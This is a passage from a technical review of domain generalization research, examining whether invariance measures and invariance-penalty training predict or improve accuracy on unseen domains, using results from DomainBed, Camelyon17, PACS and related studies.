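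The paper is inconsistent about what its two error estimates for the frozen features measure, which affects how to read the remaining error. The estimates, 0.123 at the validation hospital and 0.062 at the test hospital, are labeled e1′ in the text, the lowest error any linear classifier could reach at that hospital, but e2′ in the table, the error of the best shared classifier. If the table is right, ordinary training with weight decay left an e3 of 0.077 − 0.062 = 0.015 at the test hospital, and removing the weight decay reduced it to 0.008. If the text is right, 0.015 and 0.008 are each the sum of e2 and e3, which can't be separated using the table.

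The choice of reading also affects how to interpret an odd result at the validation hospital, where one trained classifier reached an error of 0.097, well below the estimate of 0.123. Under the text's reading, the estimate must be wrong, because no classifier can beat the true e1′. The estimate could still be right under the table's reading, since a classifier can beat e2′ if it gives up some accuracy at the training hospitals and happens to suit the new one. Galstyan and colleagues discuss the result as a poor estimate of e2′, which favours the table's reading.

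Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements epoch by epoch on a dataset with many unseen domains. Camelyon17 has too few domains for this, since its data come from only five hospitals.

### Adversarial training with unequal label frequencies

Zhao and colleagues tracked target accuracy during domain-adversarial training for domain adaptation. They used three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which differ in how often each digit occurs. Their theory predicts that under such label shift, enforcing too much invariance will raise the error in at least one domain.

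A small network with two convolutional layers was trained on four pairs of source and target domains. In all four, target accuracy climbed quickly, peaked within ten iterations, and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept rising. Anyone using only source accuracy to decide when to stop would have trained well past the peak in target accuracy.

To test whether label shift caused the decline, they increased it. In one experiment, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept all of USPS as the target. In another, they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. The decline grew, and the spread across five seeds was much smaller than the trend.

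We can calculate the effect that theory predicts if we assume that the digits were equally common to begin with. Removing 70% of the zeros leaves them at 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the source, against 50% of the target. By the same argument as for the two hospitals with different tumour frequencies, perfect invariance would make the source and target error rates add up to at least 0.27, so a network with no source errors could reach at most 73% accuracy on the target. The same calculation applies to the digits 0 to 4 as a group in the other experiment.

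These runs fit the theory well, but Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy and not distinguishability, so we can only infer from the training objective that invariance grew. They also don't show a control run with equal label frequencies. If target accuracy declined there too, ordinary overfitting to the source would explain part of the pattern. The best evidence that label frequencies matter is that accuracy declined more under stronger label shift.

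An adversarial domain classifier's output would not necessarily have filled the gap. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) tracks one while training mDSDI, a method that learns domain-invariant and domain-specific representations side by side. The classifier's accuracy on the invariant representation dropped after a few iterations and then stayed at around 30%, close to chance if there were three training domains. Meanwhile, the training loss on the labels continued to fall to nearly zero. A score that settles so early can't help choose among later checkpoints. It may also be too low, because the classifier is trained on features that keep changing to reduce its accuracy, and a new probe trained on frozen features might be more accurate.

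### Runs in which both improve

Invariance and accuracy sometimes rise together. *Two Stages Domain Invariant Representation Learners Solve the Large Co-variate Shift* (Oshima, Ishizone and Higuchi, 2024) studies domain adaptation between very different source and target domains. The method adds unlabelled data from an intermediate domain. One domain classifier is trained to separate the source from the intermediate domain, another is trained to separate the intermediate domain from the target, and the feature extractor is trained adversarially against both.

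The simplest dataset has two classes of points shaped like interleaving half-moons. The intermediate domain is the same shape rotated by, say, 30 degrees, and the target is rotated by 60. On the 60-degree target, the two-stage method averaged 83.4% accuracy over ten runs, compared with 66.0% for ordinary domain-adversarial training and 43.9% without adaptation. In plots of the learned features, the two-stage method mixed source and target points well and ordinary adversarial training did not, so the more invariant representation was also more accurate.

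Oshima and colleagues also plot three training runs: one on the half-moons, one on recognising people's activities from motion sensors, and one on inferring from electricity use whether anyone is at home. In each, the domain classifiers gradually lost the ability to separate the domains, while accuracy on held-out target data improved.

These curves show that the decline in Zhao and colleagues' runs is not inevitable. They are weak evidence that invariance drives the improvement, because the loss on the source labels fell over the same epochs, and almost anything that improves with training would have tracked target accuracy just as well. The half-moons are also a favourable case because the classes are equally common in every domain and rotation preserves all information about the label, so a network can align the domains without losing anything it needs. The feature extractor also received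 unlabelled target points throughout training, which are unavailable in domain generalization, so it learned invariance to the same change it was tested on.

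## Whether distinguishability predicts which trained network generalizes

Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 image classifiers on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. They then checked whether the networks that generalized best were also the ones whose representations made the unseen domain hard to distinguish from the training domains.

For each dataset and each choice of training domains, Vedantam and colleagues drew 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout. They trained every network for 5,000 steps and analysed the last checkpoint. The digit networks had 386,000 weights, while those for VLCS and PACS had up to 25 million. Training was ordinary, with no penalty to encourage invariance across domains, so any differences in invariance came from the settings and from chance.

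They computed the divergences between the training domains and the unseen one using half of the unseen domain's images, and measured the error on the other half. This gives invariance an advantage as a predictor, since a practical forecast could not use images from the unseen domain.

### Testing the bound

Vedantam and colleagues estimated all three terms of the adaptation bound (source error, divergence and joint optimal error λ) for their networks, using target labels to estimate λ. The bound was usually loose because the divergence term was large. λ was small, so ordinary training had produced features that would let a single classifier do well on both the training domains and the unseen one, even though it had not aligned the domains.

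A loose bound can still rank networks perfectly if it exceeds the true error by the same amount, say 0.9, for every network. Even a small excess can produce a bad ranking if it varies from network to network. On Rotated MNIST, one version of the bound was nearly tight, but its rank correlation with test-domain error was only 0.422, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

The table gives the average rank correlations with test-domain error, with and without λ. The single-source version pools the training domains, and the multi-source version treats them separately.

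| Divergence used in the bound | All three terms | Without λ |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| HΔH-divergence, single source | 0.509 | 0.152 |
| HΔH-divergence, multi-source | 0.496 | 0.136 |

Most of the bound's predictive power came from λ, as expected, because λ is computed from the labels of the domain whose error it helps to predict. Someone choosing a network for a new hospital doesn't have those labels, so only the right-hand column applies to them.

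That column ranks networks by source validation error plus H-divergence. Source validation error alone had a rank correlation of 0.712, so adding the divergence turned a good predictor into a useless one. For example, a network with a source error of 0.02 and a divergence of 0.9 ranks below one with 0.06 and 0.7, because its sum is 0.92 rather than 0.76, although it makes a third as many errors on the training domains. Divergence probably varied more between these networks than source error did, in which case it largely determined their order.

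### Measures that ranked the networks better

Vedantam and colleagues then tried measures with less theory behind them:

- *Predictive entropy* is the average of −Σ p log p over a set of images, where the p are the network's class probabilities. An output of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69, so low entropy means confident predictions.
- The *Jacobian norm* measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the pixels. It is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs.
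- The *mixup measure* blends two images and compares the output for the blend with the blend of the two outputs. If a network gives tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for two patches and 0.8 for their even blend, the squared gap is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.
- *Fisher alignment* looks for the directions in weight space along which a small change alters the outputs most. It finds them once on training images and once on images from the unseen domain, and scores how well the two sets match.
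- Two *mean-discrepancy* measures compare the representations of the training and unseen domains directly, one using MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the other using means and covariances.

They also included the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along paths through the network, and sharpness, the opposite of flatness. The "joint" and "stratified" columns combine each measure with source validation error.

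| Measure | Alone | With source error, joint | With source error, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy on the unseen domain | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Entropy on the training domains | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Path norm | 0.39 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
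| Mixup measure | 0.279 | 0.515 | 0.749 |
| HΔH-divergence, single source | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |
| H-divergence, multi-source | 0.151 | 0.36 | 0.753 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Means and covariances | 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

These numbers somewhat overstate how well the measures predict generalization. Vedantam and colleagues tried several variants of many measures and reported the best from each family. They also reversed measures where necessary to make the correlations positive, so the 0.151 for H-divergence shows how strong the relation is but doesn't establish that the more invariant networks had lower error.

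Only entropy on the unseen domain beat source validation error overall, and only because of Rotated MNIST, where its rank correlation was 0.853 against 0.744 for source error. Source error did better on the other two datasets, with 0.625 against 0.557 on VLCS and 0.732 against 0.662 on PACS. The overall figures match an average in which Rotated MNIST counts for about half. If the three datasets counted equally, source error would be slightly ahead, at 0.700 against 0.691.

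To explain the Rotated MNIST result, Vedantam and colleagues consider networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees. These networks do better, and are more confident, on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones, but each network's source error is the same in both cases. This puts source error at a disadvantage only if the ranking mixes results from both test domains. Vedantam and colleagues compute correlations within each "combination of dataset and environment" and don't make clear whether that fixes the test domain. If it fixes only the training domains, part of entropy's success comes from distinguishing easy test domains from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between networks for one hospital.

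The other measures were even less stable. The Jacobian norm had a correlation of 0.83 on Rotated MNIST and about zero on both VLCS and PACS. The correlation for Fisher alignment ranged from 0.212 on PACS to 0.585 on Rotated MNIST. The correlation for H-divergence kept the same sign on all three datasets, but its strength varied widely.

More recent work supports the idea that a network's outputs on unlabelled target images are informative about its accuracy on them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten predictors of this general kind on 1,444 networks and 29 test datasets. One learns a confidence threshold and uses the share of target images above it as the predicted accuracy. Its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.951 on artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) and 0.708 on PACS. Another, based on how often different networks agree, reached 0.991 and 0.909.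 Most of the ten did well on synthetic corruptions and much worse on natural shifts. The benchmark's main table omits source validation accuracy, so it doesn't show which predictors beat that baseline.

### A separate weight for each environment

The last two columns of the Vedantam table come from regressions that predict test-domain error as

a · (source validation error) + b · (measure),

up to a constant. In the joint version, one pair of weights has to serve all datasets and environments. Adding H-divergence to source error then *lowered* the rank correlation, from 0.712 to 0.36. A regression can always set b to zero, so this needs explaining. Probably it used the divergence to account for some test domains being harder than others, much as distance between product categories went with error on Ben-David and colleagues' reviews. A weight that suits that purpose can scramble the order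 of networks within a single environment.

In the stratified version, every environment gets its own weights. Adding H-divergence raised the correlation from 0.712 to 0.753, adding HΔH-divergence raised it to 0.772, and adding MMD raised it to 0.829, almost the same as with the Jacobian norm. Vedantam and colleagues fitted the regressions on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, so these gains are unlikely to be just overfitting. Measured invariance seems to contain information about generalization that source error lacks.

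That information seems unusable at a new hospital. Fitting a and b there requires the measured errors of dozens of networks on the hospital's labelled patches, and anyone who had those errors could just pick the best network. Using values of a and b fitted at other hospitals amounts to the joint version, in which H-divergence was harmful.

The comparison of means and covariances is a partial exception. It improved on source error even under the joint rule, with 0.733 against 0.712. The gain is small, and the paper does not describe holding out whole domains from the regressions, so the joint weights may partly reflect labelled results from the same domains on which they were judged.

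### Domain information in networks trained by other methods

*OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) measured something very close to d0′, the distinguishability among the training domains, and its results point in the opposite direction from what the invariance hypothesis predicts.

They trained networks with ordinary training and with many domain generalization methods, using DomainBed's default settings. (The paper's text mentions 22 methods, but its results list 21.) They left out one domain at a time. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe at each of several depths to tell the remaining domains apart. The datasets were Rotated MNIST, the red and green Colored MNIST, VLCS and PACS.

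Most probes did far better than chance, so none of the methods had removed domain information altogether. The exception was Colored MNIST, where the probes were only slightly better than chance, as expected when both colours are equally common in every domain. Probe accuracy was highest in the early layers on Rotated MNIST and in the middle layers on VLCS and PACS. Later layers can't add domain information that earlier ones lacked, so the middle layers must have made that information easier to extract with a linear probe.

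Networks with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in invariance. On Rotated MNIST, DeepCORAL reached 98% on unseen angles, and a class-conditional form of domain-adversarial training reached 97%. At the last layer, the probe identified the training angle 26% of the time for DeepCORAL and 55% for the adversarial method, while guessing among the five angles would be right 20% of the time.

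Zhu and colleagues then correlated each method's probe accuracy with its accuracy on the unseen domain. A positive correlation means that methods whose networks kept *more* readable domain information generalized better.

| Dataset | Methods compared | Correlation at the last layer | Range at earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 20 | 0.03 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Colored MNIST | 21 | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.44 |
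| VLCS | 21 | 0.87 | −0.15 to 0.84 |
| PACS | 17 | 0.66 | −0.59 to 0.97 |

The probes were precise, since each trained on up to 320,000 examples. But there were only about 20 methods, and a few that failed could produce much of the pattern. On Rotated MNIST, 19 of the 20 methods had accuracies between 96% and 98%, while invariant risk minimization had 70%, so the correlations there depend almost entirely on how much domain information that one method's networks kept. On VLCS, four methods scored between 44% and 53% and the other 17 between 65% and 76%. Like the collapsed representations described earlier, a network that failed to learn its task may carry little information about anything, including the domain.

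Failed runs can't fully explain the correlation on PACS. Zhu and colleagues excluded four methods there (and one on Rotated MNIST) whose accuracies were far below DomainBed's published results, and the correlation at the last layer was still 0.66. But 17 methods with default settings are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides invariance.

To remove differences between methods, Zhu and colleagues also computed a correlation within each method. These correlations were mostly positive on Rotated MNIST, Colored MNIST and PACS, and mostly negative on VLCS. For ordinary training, the last-layer correlation was 0.93 on Rotated MNIST, 0.65 on PACS and −0.87 on VLCS. But judging by the significance levels in the tables, each correlation has only one point per held-out domain (six on Rotated MNIST, four on VLCS and PACS, and three on Colored MNIST). With four points, even −0.87 could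 easily arise by chance. The points also differ in their training and test domains, so they show whether some domains are harder to predict than others, not which of several networks to choose for one domain.

Neither study supports choosing the most invariant network. Across the methods on VLCS, that rule would probably have picked one of the failures.

### Source validation accuracy as the baseline

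Source validation accuracy takes almost no compute and needs no data from the unseen domain, so an internal measure is worth using only if it better predicts which trained network generalizes. On some shifts, source validation accuracy already predicts this so well that there is almost no room for improvement.

*Accuracy on the Line* evaluated more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers on a range of distribution shifts. It plotted each model's accuracy on the new distribution against its accuracy on the original one, after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both. (Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and its inverse stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.) The points often fell very close to a straight line.

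| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A later reproduction, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A reproduction, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, no pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

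The CIFAR-10 models stayed on the line despite differences in architecture, training set size and length of training. Source accuracy explained all but 0.3% of the variance (R² = 0.997), so no measure of invariance could add much on that shift. In the study by Vedantam and colleagues, source error had an average R² of 0.608, which leaves much more variance for such a measure to explain.

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy drops on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Bounds based on divergence don't imply this. They limit how far the two accuracies can differ, so they make one predictable from the other only when the two are nearly equal.

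A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the inputs follow a normal distribution around yμ, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). In the new domain, multiply the mean by α, multiply σ by γ, and shift the mean by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The transformed accuracy becomes

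Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies near a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy in the source domain has 87.5% accuracy in the new domain, and one with 99% has 94.8%.

The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the features the classifier uses. This assumption fails if networks rely on colour and the new domain changes how colour relates to the label. Δ is then no longer random with respect to θ, and the last term can dominate.

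Camelyon17 is an exception. *Accuracy on the Line* found that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the relation between the two accuracies. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble one another, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 images, making the test images more alike in this way greatly increased the variation.

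A second measure would be most useful for this kind of shift, because source accuracy doesn't distinguish a network that performs at chance at the new hospital from one that is right 95% of the time. But Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between distinguishability and error across checkpoints for this kind of shift, even when their probe used images from the new hospital.

Other exceptions have turned up since. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, report cases in which networks with higher source accuracy do worse on the new data. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and found a linear trend on only some. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation bends the line into a moon shape. Agreement between networks is then higher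 than their accuracy, so using agreement to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data would give too high an estimate.

### Whether the benchmarks leave room for invariance

One could defend invariance by arguing that researchers have tested it on the wrong shifts. If a benchmark contains no misleading feature, the network that learns the training data best will also do best on the test domain, and a measure that detects reliance on misleading features has nothing to detect.

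In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this case against the benchmarks themselves. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the linear relation disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audit still show the relation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a network could score well by detecting the tube and then miss untreated patients.

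The argument weakens the negative results on PACS and VLCS, where distinguishability may have failed to predict generalization partly because source accuracy already predicted most of it. It doesn't explain the result on Camelyon17, where source accuracy fails too. A benchmark with the linear relation may also still be representative. If most new hospitals differ from the old ones in harmless ways, such a benchmark represents them well, and source accuracy is a sensible way to choose a network for them.

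However, averages can hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 networks per dataset for *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched each test domain for a subset of examples on which networks with higher source accuracy tend to have lower accuracy. They chose the examples using some of the networks and computed the correlation on others.

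On chest X-rays, the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy at the unseen hospital system was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. For both to be true, the better networks must gain far more on the remaining images than they lose on the subset, because the subset is more than three times as large. The search also found subsets with correlations of −0.3 or lower in other datasets:

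| Test domain | All images | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 800 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |

A search over thousands of examples is likely to find some odd subsets, but the controls are reassuring. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so the method doesn't simply collect hard or mislabelled images. The chest X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the networks used to choose the subsets and those used to test them came from different architecture families.

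Salaudeen and colleagues picked the test images that lay farthest from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Accuracy on these distant images usually still rose with source accuracy, and selecting by distance never found the subsets where the relation reverses, so distance was not a reliable warning sign. A probe on each tested network's own representation might do better than CLIP's features. This is easy to check on Camelyon17 because Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets. The test would be to compute distinguishability for a few hundred networks and see whether it ranks them correctly on the 60,000 patches where source accuracy tends to rank them backwards.

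## Whether training for invariance beats ordinary training

Correlations alone can't establish whether training a network to be more invariant makes it generalize better. To test this, researchers train networks with and without an invariance penalty and compare them on a domain left out of training. They can easily bias the comparison towards a new method by tuning it more than the baseline or by using test-domain results to choose its settings.

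Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed DomainBed to prevent both. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings of each method's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. They set aside a fifth of the images in each training domain and kept the network that did best on them, so the test domain had no influence on the choice. They repeated the procedure three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

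The table gives their 2020 results in per cent. For comparison, it also gives the results of using the test domain's labels to choose which of the 20 settings to keep.

| Method | Seven datasets, chosen on training domains | Seven datasets, chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
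| Covariance matching (DeepCORAL) | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD penalty | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |

Under the fair rule, covariance matching beat ordinary training by 0.2 points, and the other three methods did worse than ordinary training. No method in the study beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the selection rules.

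### Invariant risk minimization and the choice of network

Invariant risk minimization aims for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every domain. Finding the optimal classifier for each domain at every training step would be too slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a shortcut. They minimize the average over training domains of

R_e + β · (∂R_e/∂w at w = 1)²,

where R_e is the loss in domain e after multiplying the network's output by w. If rescaling the output would lower the loss in some domain, the derivative there isn't zero and the network pays a penalty.

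In the toy problem with colour and shape, if the loss is the squared error and the network outputs c times the colour, the derivative is 2c(c − m), where m is the average product of colour and label. That average is 0.8 in one training domain and 0.6 in the other. The best compromise is c = 0.7, which gives derivatives of −0.14 and 0.14, because larger outputs would lower the loss in the first domain and smaller outputs in the second. For shape, m is 0.5 in both domains, so c = 0.5 makes both derivatives zero. The penalty therefore distinguishes colour from shape, which a domain probe can't do here.

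The penalty has to be strong, though. Colour gives an average loss of 0.51 and shape gives 0.75, so a network that can use only one of them will use colour unless β is at least about 12. A network that switches to shape then scores worse on held-out data from the training domains, which DomainBed's fair rule uses to select networks. That probably explains the last row of the table. The search produced networks that reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST, but the rule selected ones that reached 51.8%.

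On the other six datasets, invariant risk minimization averaged lower accuracy than ordinary training even when models were selected using the test domain (69.0% versus 70.7%).

### Newer comparisons

DomainBed's numbers are old, but newer results show the same pattern. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same methods as DomainBed, with the same kind of network (a ResNet-50) and the same selection rule. Four datasets appear in both papers: PACS, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles).

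| Method | PACS, 2020 | PACS, 2026 | Four datasets, 2020 | Four datasets, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7 | 83.8 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| Covariance matching | 86.0 | 83.5 | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| MMD penalty | 85.0 | 81.4 | 60.4 | 51.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 84.6 | 79.4 | 59.2 | 52.2 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 84.4 | 81.1 | 58.7 | 52.2 |

Ordinary training's score differs by 0.6 points between the two papers, while the MMD penalty's differs by more than 9. How far a method falls behind ordinary training seems to depend heavily on implementation and tuning, so I wouldn't read much into it. None of the four invariance methods in the table beats ordinary training by more than 0.3 points in either paper. Fishr, a newer invariance method that makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains, averaged 60.8% in the 2026 results, 1 point above ordinary training.

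*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) removed one source of variation by freezing a pretrained ResNet-18 and training only a small network on top. Its table includes VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, and CIRCE, which aims for class-conditional invariance.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
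| Invariant risk minimization | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| VREx | 62.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| CIRCE | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

The three methods that train for only one kind of invariance showed no consistent gain. SaCRL, the paper's own method, gained 2 to 4 points. It measures how badly the representation violates marginal invariance, class-conditional invariance and the same-classifier condition, and puts most of the penalty on the one violated least.

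That gain may be overstated, because Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain. Ordinary training has no penalty to tune, so it couldn't benefit in the same way. SaCRL also gives extra weight to the training domains with the highest loss, which could help by itself. When they trained the whole network and held out the photographs in PACS, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. SaCRL did best on the red and green digits, but its accuracy of 45.2% was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

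### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Ordinary training on several domains may already favour shared features. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) made two domains from MNIST digits, one in which the background's shade of grey revealed the digit and one in which the background's texture did. A network trained on either domain alone learned the shortcut and got 16.4% or 14.8% of plain digits right. Training on both raised this to 24%. Their explanation is that neither shortcut works for all the training data, so the network gains more from the features the domains share. But the effect was far from complete, since 24% is still poor for ten classes.

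The same tendency appeared on PACS, where adding styles improved accuracy on the held-out style even when the number of training images was fixed. But the added styles also brought the training data closer to the test style, so the improvement could have come from learning features shared across styles or from training on more similar images.

The choice of network has affected accuracy far more than any invariance penalty. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that ordinary training with the same optimizer and data augmentation averaged 73% on PACS with AlexNet and 89% with Inception-ResNet, although they used the test domain to select models.

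If this explanation is right, a penalty should also help when style is a clue to the class. Sivaprasad and colleagues created that situation with a harder version of PACS, in which each class is missing from one randomly chosen style. A network might see dogs in every style except sketches, for example. Ordinary training performed poorly, and a method that masks style-specific features improved on it by 8% on average.

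### A benchmark beyond images

In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to video, sound, text and vibration-sensor data in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, on six datasets. The tasks were recognizing actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, and chose among these settings using data from the training domains.

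They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training and that no method is best everywhere. On HAC, a dataset of actions performed by people, animals and cartoon characters, the best method using video and sound scored 70.95% (standard deviation across seeds 1.26), and ordinary training scored 68.93% (1.59).

One of the nine, JAT, tests invariance directly because it applies domain-adversarial training to the representation of each signal and to the combined one. It did somewhat better than the headline result suggests. In the main comparisons with several training domains, JAT's average accuracy exceeded that of ordinary training in all ten combinations of task and signals, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. However, eight of the ten reuse the same two datasets, so they are not independent, and in the one setting with results for each seed, ordinary training beat JAT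 on one of three seeds. With newer transformer networks, the gains were 0.04 and 1.5 points.

I think this is weak evidence that adversarial training helps a little on these tasks. Methods with other aims often helped more. On motor faults, JAT gained 1 point, while MOOSA, which adds puzzles such as predicting one signal from another, gained 8.

### Invariance shared by some domains

Nguyen and colleagues think the trouble lies in demanding the same invariance of all domains. They write the goal as maximizing

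I(Z; Y) − β Σ_{i<j} I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j}),

the information that the representation Z carries about the label, minus a penalty for each pair of training domains that it can tell apart within a class. Adding a domain adds pairs, and no penalty is negative, so the best achievable value can only fall or stay the same. If invariance is exact, all the penalties are zero and what falls is the information about the label. (The proof treats that information as unaffected by adding a domain's data, which is a simplification.)

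Nguyen and colleagues give an example with four domains and two features. In domains 1 and 2, the first feature equals the label and the second is noise. In domains 3 and 4, the two are swapped. Neither feature has the same class-conditional distribution in every domain, so they argue that a globally invariant representation must give up at least one of them.

I don't think the example shows this. Suppose both features are +1 or −1 and the noise is a fair coin. In all four domains, their sum is then +2 or 0 for class +1 and −2 or 0 for class −1. The sum is invariant within each class and allows 75% accuracy, the most any classifier can reach on the pooled domains without knowing which domain an example came from. More generally, the output of any classifier that is right everywhere is class-conditionally invariant. Global invariance does hurt performance when some domains are harder than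 others, as in the earlier case of the hospital with a poor scanner.

The proposed remedy, MESSI, still makes sense as engineering. It is a mixture of experts, meaning several small networks and a router that decides how much each contributes to a given image. For each expert, class and pair of domains, MESSI penalizes the distance between the two sets of representations with weight

σ(4ρᵢ) · σ(4ρⱼ),

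where ρᵢ is the average share of that class in domain i that the router sends to the expert, and σ is the logistic function. The weight is 0.96 if the expert handles the class in both domains and 0.25 if it handles it in neither. So the method relaxes alignment outside the subset by a factor of about four rather than dropping it.

With the same kind of pretrained transformer, MESSI averaged 66.2% on the four datasets, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training and 64.2% for an earlier mixture of experts. It reached 90.9% on PACS, but much of that gain came from the architecture. The next table collects the PACS controls, which all use the same mixture of experts. The extra routing terms encourage confident routing, balanced use of the experts and differences between them.

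| Alignment | Without the extra routing terms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| All pairs of domains equally | – | 87.1 |
| Pairs weighted by the router | 88.6 | 90.9 |

The net gain over a plain mixture of experts is 1.8 points. Global alignment made almost no difference when added to the extra routing terms, raising the result from 86.9% to 87.1%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that global alignment hurts because they compare the 87.1% with the 89.1% in the top row, but that comparison also includes the effect of the routing terms. Weighted alignment helped only when combined with the routing terms.

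A second experiment, which varied the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of images fixed, fits the shrinkage argument better. It used digits that differ in rotation and in how colour relates to the label. With a weak covariance penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine domains and fell to 69.4% with 17. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it fell from a peak of 67.7% to 59.8%. MESSI's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.5%, staying close to the ceiling of about 75% that the deliberately wrong labels impose. The table has no row for ordinary training, so some of the decline may come from having fewer images per domain.

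### What a null result can mean

Most of these tables give only accuracy. Suppose covariance matching and ordinary training both score 84% on sketches. The penalty may have made the representations invariant without improving accuracy, it may have been too weak to change them much, or it may have aligned the training styles but not sketches. Only a probe can distinguish these cases. A penalty could plausibly fail to make representations invariant, since Zhu and colleagues could still use probes to read the domain from most networks, including those trained for invariance.

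Fair model selection may make this worse. If strong penalties reduce accuracy on the training domains, selecting for that accuracy will tend to favor weak penalties, and the benchmark will compare ordinary training with something very close to it.

Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measure both domain invariance and out-of-distribution generalization. On a single split of PACS, they varied the strength of a class-conditional penalty and trained probes to identify the training domain within each class. Chance accuracy for the probes is 33%.

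| Penalty strength | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.001 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

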